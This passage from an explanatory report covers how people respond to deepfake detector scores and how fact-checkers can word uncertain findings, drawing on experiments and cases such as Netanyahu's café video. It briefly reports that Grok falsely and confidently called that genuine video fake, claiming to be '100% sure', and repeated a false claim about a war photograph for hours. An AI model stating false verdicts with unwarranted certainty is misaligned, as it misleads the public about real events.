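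This suggests that many readers would treat "inconclusive" as "probably fake". But the participants' choices in the test don't match what they said about themselves. Before they learned from a few examples, they recognised 78% of the real images but only 42% of the AI ones, so they accepted most AI images as real. They may have been describing a suspicion they felt after learning how often they had been fooled. A reader who has just heard a politician call a recording fake might feel similarly suspicious, but the study did not test that.

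### What a detector's score does to people's judgement

In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) studied how people respond to machine verdicts on videos. They put 50 short videos of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes, on a website. Participants used a slider to rate each video, from completely confident it was genuine to completely confident it was a deepfake. They then saw the probability given by the model that had won a major detection contest, and could change their rating.

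The 304 participants identified 66% of the videos correctly on their own and 73% after seeing the model's probability. They changed their answer in only 24% of cases, and in 12% of cases the change crossed the midpoint between real and fake. The model alone was right on 80% of these videos, but on only 65% of the full contest set of 4,000. People who copied the model would therefore have done better in this experiment, but not reliably elsewhere.

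Seeing the model's probability made participants about 10 percentage points more accurate on the 40 videos that the model classified correctly. On the ten where it was wrong or undecided, they became 2.7 points less accurate on average. The largest drop in accuracy was 18 points, on a blurry deepfake that the model rated only 28% likely to be fake.

Participants' accuracy fell more when the model was confidently wrong about famous people. The researchers added deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which the model gave only a 2% and 8% probability of being fake. After participants saw these scores, the share who recognised the video as fake fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin. Many gave up a correct judgement even though people had useful knowledge that the model lacked, such as whether these leaders speak English in public.

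Both of these results were misses, though they often raise concern about false alarms. The published percentages imply that, of the 25 genuine videos in the main set, the model called 19 real, scored six at 50–50 and called none fake. The study therefore can't show what happens when a detector confidently calls a genuine video fake, as Hive did with Netanyahu's.

The study gives some evidence about undecided scores. Participants became less accurate on eight of the ten videos where the model failed. Only four of those ten were deepfakes, so at least four of the eight were genuine videos with a 50–50 score. Participants had judged genuine videos correctly 75% of the time, and an even score seems to have made them doubt some of those judgements. They may have thought the score meant an even chance of a fake, when it meant the tool couldn't tell. The drops in accuracy were probably small, and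 the website had told participants that half the videos were deepfakes, so 50% was a reasonable starting point in that setting.

The task itself also made people more suspicious. With each extra video, recruited participants became 0.9% more likely to call any video a deepfake. By the last video they were about 18% better at spotting fakes and 18% worse at recognising genuine videos, without becoming more accurate overall.

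The experiment dates from around the end of 2020, and both fakes and detectors have changed since then. A later comparison, *Is this real?*, found that an algorithm beat people on still images of faces, where people did no better than chance, but people beat an algorithm on video. Whether readers should defer to a detector depends on the detector and the type of file, and a reader who sees only a percentage knows little about either.

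#### Machine verdicts on voices

Sound is the hardest material for response forces like WITNESS's, so experiments with voices are especially relevant. *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that exposes cloned voices on phone calls by asking the caller to do something cloning software handles badly, such as whispering or speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth. In one test, 91 people made 8,372 judgements on whether recordings were real or fake. After each judgement, they learned the machine's verdict and could revise their answer. The researchers told them beforehand that the machine was right 87.7% of the time.

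Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.4%. When participants were wrong and the machine was right, they switched to the correct answer 45.4% of the time. When they were right and the machine was wrong, they gave up the correct answer 29.8% of the time.

On average, participants relied on the machine too little. When it disagreed with a participant, it was right in 1,720 of 2,446 cases (70%), but participants switched to its answer in only 41% of the disagreements. Always following the machine would have raised their accuracy to 87.7%. However, participants also abandoned 216 correct answers when they switched, because they could not easily tell good advice from bad.

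The average gain is a poor guide to how machine verdicts affect people who already believe a genuine recording. The machine disagrees with them only when it is wrong, so its verdict can only change their answers for the worse. If the 29.8% rate applied, a false alarm would lead about three in ten of them to disbelieve the recording. Mittal and colleagues do not report false alarms separately from misses, so the true rate for false alarms could be higher or lower.

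People became more confident when the machine's verdict matched their own, by about eight points when both were correct and about nine when both were wrong. Someone who already suspects that a genuine recording is fake would presumably become surer if the machine wrongly flagged it.

The researchers sometimes gave a brief reason with the verdict, such as vocal distortion or a mismatch in the spoken text. Giving a reason made no significant difference to how often people accepted a correction (42.4% with a reason, 43.0% without). Mittal and colleagues recommend two tags for suspicious calls, "Deepfake-Likely" and "Deepfake-Certainly", to show how confident the machine is. They did not test whether people respond differently to the two tags.

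### Confident accusations

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people can be less willing to follow a machine when it is more confident. In this study of lie detection, 373 people judged short written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, some of them partly invented. Each account came with a score from a made-up AI lie detector, from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

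Participants' ratings differed from the detector's much more when it labelled an account a lie than when it labelled one truthful. On average, they rated accounts labelled as lies 19 points closer to "true" than the detector had, but rated accounts labelled truthful only 5 points closer to "lie". The gap between people and the detector grew as the detector became more confident, especially for accounts it labelled lies.

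Part of that growth may come from how the researchers measured it. Someone who put every suspected lie at −10 would be 5 points away from a detector score of −15 and 35 points away from a score of −45. The gap would grow with the detector's confidence even though the person agreed with every accusation. When the researchers ignored the direction of the gap and measured only its size, it did not grow with confidence for the accurate detector. A three-way pattern linking accuracy, confidence and accusation also disappeared when they put back the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

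The harm from disagreeing with the accurate detector is clearer. A randomly chosen true account had a 0.90 chance of getting a higher truth score than a randomly chosen lie when the detector worked alone, but only a 0.76 chance when people gave the scores with its advice. With the poor detector, the chances were 0.57 for people and 0.54 for the detector, too close to tell apart, so people gained little from correcting its advice. Those who thought they were better than the detector tended to move further from its advice.

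*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that in breast cancer diagnosis, low confidence from the AI reduced people's trust in it and their agreement with it. High confidence slightly increased trust but also slightly reduced people's performance, probably because they relied on the AI too much.

The difference may come from what the verdict implies about another person. Calling someone a liar is socially risky, and people usually assume that others are honest. Reading a scan involves no accusation. An authenticity finding can imply one against either side, since "this is fake" suggests that whoever published the recording was deceptive or careless, and "this is genuine" suggests that the person denying it is lying. Readers who are reluctant to accuse anyone could therefore resist a firm finding in either direction, and the lie-detection study gives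 no way to predict which.

### Advice against independent judgement

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses Groh's data in a larger analysis of how to combine human and machine judgments. The analysis covers ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on subjects that included skin cancer, hotel reviews, news headlines and deepfakes. It compares two procedures. In the first, a person judges the case with the AI's advice and has the final say. In the second, a person and the AI judge it separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

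The separate procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, because people often ignored good advice. When the AI was right and the person had first given a different answer, the person switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of cases. The second person, working independently, agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. The separate procedure took more work, since it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

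The result is less favourable for protecting genuine recordings than the average suggests. When the AI was wrong, people who had its advice stuck to their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the independent tiebreaker rejected the AI's error only 47% of the time. On these cases, the separate procedure was about 12 points less accurate than the advice procedure. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

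The separate procedure caught more of the positive cases, such as lesions, in all ten datasets, but it correctly cleared more of the negative cases in only five. A newsroom that considers a false alarm on real evidence worse than a missed fake would need to know how often the procedure correctly clears real material of the kind the newsroom handles. The tiebreakers also did poorly on cases the AI got wrong, which suggests that cases that mislead software often mislead people too.

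Presenting a machine's verdict differently can also make people use it more. In Josephs, Fosco and Oliva's *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (2024), 298 people rated videos, then saw a model's verdict and could revise their ratings. Some read a sentence saying whether the model estimated the video to be real or fake. Others saw the video again, with any face the model classified as fake rippling and warping. People changed their answers more often after seeing the distorted faces, and became more accurate on deepfakes that were hard to spot.

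The model in that experiment was always right, and the researchers analysed only the fake videos, so the results show the benefit of a persuasive warning but not the harm it can do when it is wrong. A model that wrongly distorted a genuine face would presumably persuade people just as well, and the sight of that distorted face could be harder to forget than an incorrect written warning.

Showing a probability also does little to teach people what to look for. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Groh's experiment to see how well people used visible features of the videos. The model made good use of flickering faces, which often reveal a deepfake, but people used them much less well. Seeing the model's probability helped people somewhat, but they still left much of that information unused. Guo and colleagues suggest explaining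 how the model decides, but they did not test any explanations, and the short reasons in PITCH made no difference.

### Readers with a stake in the answer

Readers in these experiments with machine advice had no political stake in the answer, and nobody was denying the evidence. Groh and colleagues chose unknown actors making uncontroversial statements. Tang and colleagues chose health claims because they expected less partisanship than with politics. Loconte and colleagues did not tell participants what would happen to a person they called a liar. A reader who sees a damaging video of a favourite politician is in a very different position.

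Josephs and colleagues found that people who were more confident at the start were less likely to revise their answers after seeing the model's verdict, regardless of how accurate they were. Supporters and opponents of a politician are often confident for reasons unrelated to the recording, so they will probably use machine verdicts more selectively. They might accept a score that suits them and ignore one that doesn't.

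Anger may also make people doubt genuine recordings. Groh and colleagues made some participants angry before the task, using a method unrelated to the videos. Anger had no clear effect on accuracy overall, but it made people 5.2 percentage points less accurate on genuine videos. After seeing the model's probability, angry participants were more likely to correct themselves on genuine videos, and anger then had no significant effect on accuracy. A good detector might reduce some unjustified suspicion. But the model had no false alarms on the genuine videos in the main set, so it could only reassure people about those videos or leave them unsure.

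People may also respond differently to a verdict they asked for. Loconte and colleagues describe earlier research in which participants could choose whether to see a lie detector's prediction. Those who asked for it were more likely to follow an accusation than those who received it without asking. The people who ran Netanyahu's café video through a detector had asked for a verdict, and some of them probably hoped for a particular one. Everybody else saw the 96.9% score in a post by someone who had already decided what it meant. The machine-advice experiments showed people the score directly, so they don't measure how much the poster's interpretation adds to its influence.

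## Ways to word an uncertain finding

Checkers choose the numbers and sentences that other people will repost, though they cannot control how people repost a finding. They can choose among several policies, but almost no experiment has compared them. Advice on wording counts as "tested" if an experiment has measured its effect on people judging recordings, "inferred" if the evidence comes from related experiments, such as those on climate forecasts, and "untested" if it rests only on argument or individual cases.

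### Five competing policies

#### Publishing the score

The best argument for publishing a detector's score is that anyone with the same file and tool can check whether the fact-checker reported it honestly. Leaving a score out also rarely keeps it private. X users got the 96.9% figure for Netanyahu's café video from a public tool on the day he posted it, and a fact-check that omitted the figure could not have explained why the figure was wrong.

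The main objection to reporting a detector's score is that readers misunderstand it. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), a guide from Columbia University's Tow Center, gives the example of a picture that a tool rates "70 percent human". A reporter cannot tell from this score which parts AI changed, let alone whether the picture is truthful. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), which is about text detectors, describes a hypothetical professor who accuses a student of cheating because a tool returned "95% AI", and who has no reasons to give at the hearing beyond that number.

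Professionals can misuse scores too. Biswas points out that platforms and newsrooms use them to decide which files need a closer look. A high-confidence error does the most harm there, because the file never reaches a person who might notice it.

Young and colleagues worry that detector scores could help forgers. Someone with access to a detector can make a fake, check its score, alter it slightly and keep every change that lowers the score. A tool that answers only "fake" or "real" helps much less, because most small changes leave the answer the same. This is a good reason not to offer the public unlimited scoring. It is a weak reason to leave one score out of a fact-check, because a forger learns almost nothing from a single score for someone else's file.

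Checkers should publish a score if people are already quoting it or if the checkers know how often the tool is wrong about similar files, and otherwise leave it out. This advice is an inference from the Dutch experiment, in which an accusation that people found only moderately believable still made them trust a genuine video less.

#### Using defined words with ranges

A checker could instead use one fixed scale for every finding, with terms such as "very likely genuine (over 90%)". Readers of climate reports understood such terms better when the percentage range appeared beside them. A fixed scale also makes it harder to treat one politician more leniently than another.

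The scale needs a probability, though, and most detector scores aren't probabilities. The checker has to combine all the evidence and assume a base rate, so two honest checkers may reach different figures. A denier can also quote the remaining doubt: "Experts admit there is up to a 10% chance that it's fake." Still, leaving the number out would probably be worse, because people tend to read "very likely" as closer to 50% than the writer means.

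A single number cannot distinguish evenly balanced evidence from a lack of evidence. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a text misinformation detector that gives a score, a risk band and a caution index. The index is higher when the tool's signals disagree, and it helps people pick out texts for expert review. A fact-checker could make the same distinction in words: "The evidence points slightly towards a fake, but we have very little of it." The advice to print ranges is inferred, and the separate statement of caution is untested.

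#### Giving the evidence without a verdict

Checkers who list the evidence without giving a verdict cannot publish a wrong one, and readers can combine that evidence with what they already know. *Show, Don't TELL* argues that giving reasons also makes errors easier to forgive. If a detector that called the U.S. Constitution AI-written had explained that it recognised a famous text, the user might have understood the mistake.

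However, a list makes weak and strong evidence look equal. Besides the score and the supposed visual faults in the café video, some users cited the guards' face masks as a sign that the footage dated from the pandemic. Nilsson-Julien (2026) explains in the Euronews article *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* that Netanyahu's guards have worn masks before to hide their identities. The café's own pictures and a matching interior suggested that the video was real. Anyone who counted the items would have decided that it was fake, although the café's pictures alone outweighed all the doubts.

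Such a list is also easy to lengthen. The X account that attacked the New York Times photograph of Tehran also posted a "normal map" of it. This 3D graphics technique turns the brightness changes in any flat picture into coloured patterns, and it cannot detect AI. The journalist Craig Silverman, quoted by anlen and Alimardani, calls such displays "forensic cosplay".

A checker who has reached a conclusion should state it and then give the evidence, strongest first. This is untested.

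#### Waiting for contextual verification

If a checker waits until the analysis is finished before publishing, a denier has no partial finding to quote. In *TRIED*, a 2026 paper on a benchmark for detection tools, anlen and Wojciak report that some specialists in WITNESS's response force already decline cases when the file is too poor in quality to analyse.

But others don't wait for specialists' findings before judging a video. On the day the café video appeared, Grok replied that "nothing like this real event exists", NDTV reported. Asked again, it replied that it was "100% sure", according to NewsX. The next day Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published an article calling the video fake. BOOM published the specialists' findings four days after Tasnim's article.

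Waiting can also hurt someone who is telling the truth. In January 2024 a recording spread in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks, which the principal denied making. CJR recounts that several local outlets reported that the clip was unverified, but many journalists still went to interview parents about it, and the principal received death threats. In April, officials announced that an employee had made the recording with a voice-cloning tool. Calling the clip unverified did little to help the principal while reporters were covering the reaction to it. A newsroom that withholds its verdict should also hold back coverage that assumes the recording is real.

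Confirmation may never come in some places, such as a city under an internet blackout, and waiting indefinitely helps whoever wants people to forget the recording. One untested compromise is to publish a short notice: "We are checking this recording with the café and will report again tomorrow." The notice should not mention AI unless the accusation that the recording is fake is already widespread, because a tentative suspicion can do some of the same harm as a verdict.

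#### Giving detailed results only to trained checkers

Young and colleagues suggest giving trusted partners limited access to detectors without confidence scores, so even specialists would see only a "fake" or "real" label. But anlen and Wojciak argue that neither a score nor a bare label is enough for fact-checkers. They want tools to describe their training material and limits, and to identify the manipulated part of the recording. A developer cannot fully satisfy both proposals, since an explanation that helps a fact-checker can also help a forger. As a compromise, anlen and Wojciak recommend that developers publish what a tool is designed to detect but keep private the specific patterns it looks for.

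People with training can still be misled by a detector's result. CJR describes a 2024 experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists sometimes relied too heavily on detectors, especially when the result matched their first instinct or their other checks had led nowhere. When the result contradicted their other checks, some began to doubt work they had already done.

Restricting the details would also leave the public to rely on free detection websites. People would have to weigh a specialist's unexplained "genuine" against a screenshot showing 96.9%, and those who distrust the newsroom could not check its work. It seems better to give everyone a short finding with a link to the tools used, their versions, their results and their known error rates. Only the detection methods and unlimited access to scoring need to stay private. This arrangement is also untested.

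### What professional guidance asks for

There are no settled guidelines for what detection tools should communicate, according to anlen and Wojciak, who propose a standard factsheet for each tool. Existing guidance is written partly for developers and partly for journalists.

The checklist in the earlier edition of *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak (2025), gives the most detailed guidance. A detection tool can score up to 177 points on it. Under three of its items, developers should replace "real" and "fake" with language of degrees, point to the moment or region that looks synthetic, and make sure an inconclusive result still gives the user something useful for other kinds of verification.

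These items carry little weight in the total. The seven that deal directly with explaining results and uncertainty are worth 21 points together. A tool that failed all seven but passed everything else would score 156 and still count as "truly effective", since the threshold is 143. Newsrooms choosing a tool should therefore look at the answers to those seven items as well as the total.

For journalists, the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* recommends naming the tools used, describing their known limits and explaining what their confidence levels mean. The WITNESS staff who wrote it tested several public detectors in February 2024. One tool rated an AI-made phone call imitating President Biden 74% likely to be fake. When they played the call aloud, recorded it and tested the copy, the result was "highly likely real". A published finding should therefore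 identify the tool used and the copy of the file tested.

In June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code for companies that make or use generative AI (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, signatories must offer ways to detect their AI content and present the results clearly. The code leaves forensic detection optional because the technology is not yet mature enough. The clarity requirement therefore applies mainly to tools that check for watermarks and other markings, and does little about forensic detectors that flag genuine recordings as fake.

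Forensic scientists have the most developed practice for wording uncertain findings. They report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is under one explanation as under another, and leave the court to judge how probable each explanation is overall. A fact-checker could write, "We would be about 18 times as likely to get this result from an AI-generated clip as from a phone recording."

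A likelihood ratio has to compare the two explanations in dispute. A flag may give moderate support to "AI altered this file" over "AI did not alter this file", but almost none to "AI invented the scene" over "a phone blurred the background of a real scene". Most of the tools that NewsGuard tested flagged harmless edits nearly as often as serious ones. In court, a judge or jury weighs the ratio against the other evidence. Readers of a fact-check have no one to do this for them, so the checker should also give an overall conclusion. The advice to state a ratio is inferred from mock trials, in which numbers conveyed an expert's meaning better than words.

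### The Unspectacular Feed prototype

In LeeYouk's prototype social media feed, the Unspectacular Feed, creators record how they used AI, why, and on which part of a picture. A detector then checks each picture. The feed labels each post "Disclosed by Uploader", "Possible AI Involvement" if the detector flags a picture that the creator did not declare, or "No AI involvement detected". Viewers can tap the label to see the detector's confidence, training data and measured accuracy. The design goals go beyond this to include error rates, test conditions and known failures.

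LeeYouk tested the detector on 400 images, half of them real. It caught 73% of the fully generated images but only 35% of real photographs edited with AI, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the real images. Overall accuracy was about 75%, but in this test a flag was right 92% of the time and a clean result only 67% of the time. A panel with one accuracy figure would make flags look less reliable than they are and clean results more reliable, so it should give a separate figure for each.

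Fifteen American viewers looked at nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, three with fully generated pictures, three with partly AI-made ones and three with untouched photographs. Fourteen viewers said they understood the difference between a creator's declaration and an automatic flag. Twelve believed the system could identify AI content accurately, although the detector had missed almost half of the AI images in LeeYouk's test. One viewer did not know how the datasets listed in the panel worked but said, "It does appear very confident though." For that viewer, the confidence figure seems to have mattered more than the information meant to put it in context.

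The viewers gave a flagged picture of a supposed strike on a radar station an average of 1.80 out of 5 for authenticity, though the detector's confidence was only 51%. They gave a simulated airstrike, which its creator had declared to be simulated, an average of 2.47, and the detector's confidence was 98%. The pictures differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but there is no sign in the ratings that viewers treated 51% as a near tie between real and fake.

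Another viewer asked what would happen if the detector flagged something real. Nobody in the study saw that happen, because the detector flagged none of the three untouched photographs. LeeYouk also showed only AI pictures that the detector had caught, and it had no comparison group without the panel. Publishing a detector's error rates is thus untested as a way to protect genuine recordings from false alarms.

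A separate group of 15 creators used the form to describe three pictures each. One creator labelled three still pictures as "audio cleanup", and nine creators attached a source image for a picture that had come without one. Asking people for more detail also produced more false detail, so a checker who relies on an uploader's account of the editing should attribute it to the uploader.

### Five findings, worded badly and better

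#### A tool finds a watermark

Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Netanyahu In Front Of Whiteboard Plan Involving "SPAIN"* (2026) answers its headline question by reporting that an online tool concluded "the image was generated using OpenAI tools". If the tool had found OpenAI's watermark, that wording would be too strong, because a watermark shows only that OpenAI's software processed the file. Lead Stories then adds something more useful, that it found no matching reports from established outlets. A better wording would combine the two:

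> We found no original of this picture and no news report of the scene. The file carries OpenAI's watermark, so an OpenAI tool made or changed at least part of it. We conclude that the scene is invented.

The conclusion rests on both the search and the watermark. If the search had found an original photograph of the same whiteboard, the watermark would still be real, but the last sentence would be "Somebody used AI to remove a lamp, and the whiteboard is genuine." This wording is an inference from experiments in which people took a label about AI as a judgement about truth.

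#### One detector flags a compressed clip

A poor wording is "AI detector finds video 87% likely to be fake." If the score is already circulating, this is better:

> People are sharing an 87% score from one detector. Nobody has measured how often that detector is wrong about clips compressed by messaging apps, so we cannot use the score to judge this one. We are looking for the original file.

The original file matters because compression can make a detector miss deepfakes or flag real recordings. If nobody is quoting the score, the checker should publish nothing about it and keep investigating. This advice is also inferred from the Dutch experiment.

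#### The tools disagree

"Experts are divided over the photograph" is a poor way to report that two programs out of five flagged it, because no expert has given an opinion. Suppose the picture is a news photograph like Erfan Kouchari's from Tehran, and a second photographer took pictures of the same scene:

> The photograph is genuine. Another photographer recorded the same scene seconds later from a different position. Two of the five detection tools we tried flagged it, but such tools often disagree about genuine news photographs.

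NewsGuard's audit supports the last sentence. Without a second photographer, the checker should write, "The tools disagree, and we have no other evidence. We do not know whether this photograph is genuine." Explaining that tools often disagree might stop readers from taking the disagreement as a sign of fakery, but this is untested.

#### The tools find nothing

A checker can get this wrong in two opposite ways. "Verified: no AI" turns weak evidence into a guarantee, and as the Reuters Institute guide points out, even a real recording may show a staged scene. "We found no signs of AI, but deepfakes are getting harder to spot" adds a general warning to a particular recording. For the clip of the Nigerian senator, a better wording would be:

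> The video is probably genuine. The woman who posted it says it is real, and the senator's office has produced no evidence to contradict her. Three detection tools found no signs of AI, but they miss many fakes, so we have given their results little weight.

The best-supported advice on wording is to leave out general warnings about deepfakes, because experiments found that such warnings made people rely less on real videos. The advice to mention the witness before the detection tools is inferred from the weak evidence effect, since readers who see a weak reason first may assume that the checker has nothing better.

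Checkers should also be careful with the phrase "there's no evidence this clip is real." Full Fact used it in *Is a viral clip of JFK disagreeing with Israeli policy real*, and rated the clip false for that reason and because experts thought AI had probably been used. That was reasonable because archivists and reporters preserved the president's public remarks. Using the same phrase about a lone witness's phone video would imply that the video is fake just because nothing corroborates it.

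A finding about AI also doesn't establish whether the caption is accurate. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that the news agency AFP published more than 500 fact-checks in the first month or so of the Iran war, and that only a fifth to a quarter involved AI. In the other cases, a correct result of "no AI found" would not have exposed the falsehood.

#### Context confirms a recording that a detector flagged

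Hive's result for the café video was "likely to be AI-Generated" with a score of 96.9%, which an X account turned into "96.9% created with AI and is not real". The tool itself had no information about the café, so it could not have reported that the visit was real. But it could have returned a message that was harder to misuse:

> This file strongly resembles video that AI made or edited (score: 0.969). Filters and blurred backgrounds can cause this result in genuine footage. The score does not show whether the event happened.

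A fact-checker could have gone further on the same day, because the café had already posted its own pictures:

> Netanyahu visited the Sataf café on March 15, and the café has published its own pictures of the visit. Hive's detector wrongly flagged his video as AI, with a score of 96.9%.

Readers who stop after the first sentence know what happened. The word "wrongly" comes before the score, so it is hard to crop the sentence to leave only the accusation. Euronews did the same in its headline, which said Grok had "falsely branded" the clip AI. Once specialists had examined the video, the fact-checker could have added, "The blurred background probably misled the detector."

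Telling readers what really happened follows a suggestion by the researchers behind the hit-and-run experiments, but nobody has tested this rewording.

### Keeping a finding accurate after publication

#### Screenshots without their caveats

Nilsson-Julien reports that Tasnim's article reproduced a screenshot of an X post showing a detector's result. Any explanation on the detector's own page was then two steps away from the reader. A caveat therefore has to be in the same sentence or box as the result. Tool makers could also print the file name, date and tool version beside the result, and stop displaying a large percentage on its own.

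The Unspectacular Feed places a creator's explanation over the altered part of the picture, so the explanation stays with the picture when someone shares it. LeeYouk acknowledges that people can still remove it. A caveat inside the picture also doesn't prevent people from inventing results, such as the fabricated heatmaps of the Tehran photographs. A link to the original result would let readers check whether a screenshot is real. Neither the overlaid explanation nor the link has been tested.

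#### "AI edited" and "did not happen"

After the strike on the school in Minab, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's backpack smeared with blood and dust. AFP found that the picture was very likely AI-generated. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that Google's watermark checker identified a similar picture, posted by the Iranian embassy in Austria, as made with Google's AI. The strike was real, and Chopra quotes a Reddit user who wrote of the backpack, "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real." Others can just as easily argue that the event is false because the picture is. President Trump wrote during the same war that "Buildings and Ships that are shown to be on fire are not", and blamed AI.

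A finding should cover the picture and the event separately, for example, "AI made this picture of a backpack. The strike on the school happened." This recommendation is an inference from the experiment in which "AI-Generated" labels made people less likely to believe true claims.

The same separation matters for small edits. One post in LeeYouk's study showed an aerial photograph of the graves of Iranian schoolgirls. The creator had used AI to remove an excavator so that viewers could count the graves more accurately, and the post disclosed this. Viewers rated the picture's authenticity 3.47 out of 5. One of them trusted the post a little less because the editing seemed "inauthentic and unnecessary". Nobody saw the unedited photograph, so the study does not show how much the edit reduced trust. A newsroom can avoid the question by publishing the original.

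#### "Inconclusive" is no evidence of fakery

A checker who publishes an inconclusive result should explain the cause and what follows from it:

> We could not test this recording, because loud music covers the sounds that the tools analyse. This is not evidence that the recording is fake or that it is genuine.

An uncertain finding usually has a specific cause. anlen and Wojciak describe music drowning out the supposed voice of Georgia's president, and overlapping voices in a phone call attributed to an Indian politician. Readers who know the cause can see that the problem lies with the file or the tool.

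If somebody seems to have degraded the file deliberately, the checker should report that instead of including the second sentence. The need for the sentence in other cases is an inference from the survey in which most people leaned towards "AI-generated" when they could not decide. Nobody has tested whether the sentence would change their minds.

#### A visible record of corrections

Grok's false statements about the café video were still on X when Nilsson-Julien wrote about them, and X did not answer when Euronews asked why. In another case, EBU Spotlight describes how Grok repeated for hours that a real photograph of war damage was old. Deleting such an answer would stop new readers from finding it, but people with a screenshot would not learn that it was wrong.

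A checker who changes a verdict should do so at the same web address, so that old links lead to the correction, and should keep the old wording visible and give the date and reason for the change. The Unspectacular Feed keeps a similar history of what a creator first disclosed and later changed. But it also marks detector-flagged posts in red on the creator's profile if the creator declared no AI use, so a false alarm could damage an honest photographer's reputation. LeeYouk concedes that the prototype does not adequately prevent or repair this harm. A fair history would show that the checker withdrew the flag, and would remove the flag from the creator's record.

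People who have to defend genuine work need a lasting record too. Kouchari's comparison of his original and edited photographs got 615 likes before he deleted it, according to anlen and Alimardani, who had kept screenshots. If a fact-checker had published the comparison, it could have stayed available after Kouchari gave up.

Changing a verdict silently is riskier than recording the change in a public log, because a screenshot of the old version then looks like proof of a cover-up. A log does give people who distrust fact-checkers a list of mistakes to quote. Public logs are untested, and so is the more basic assumption that a correction can restore trust in a genuine recording after a fact-checker has called it fake.
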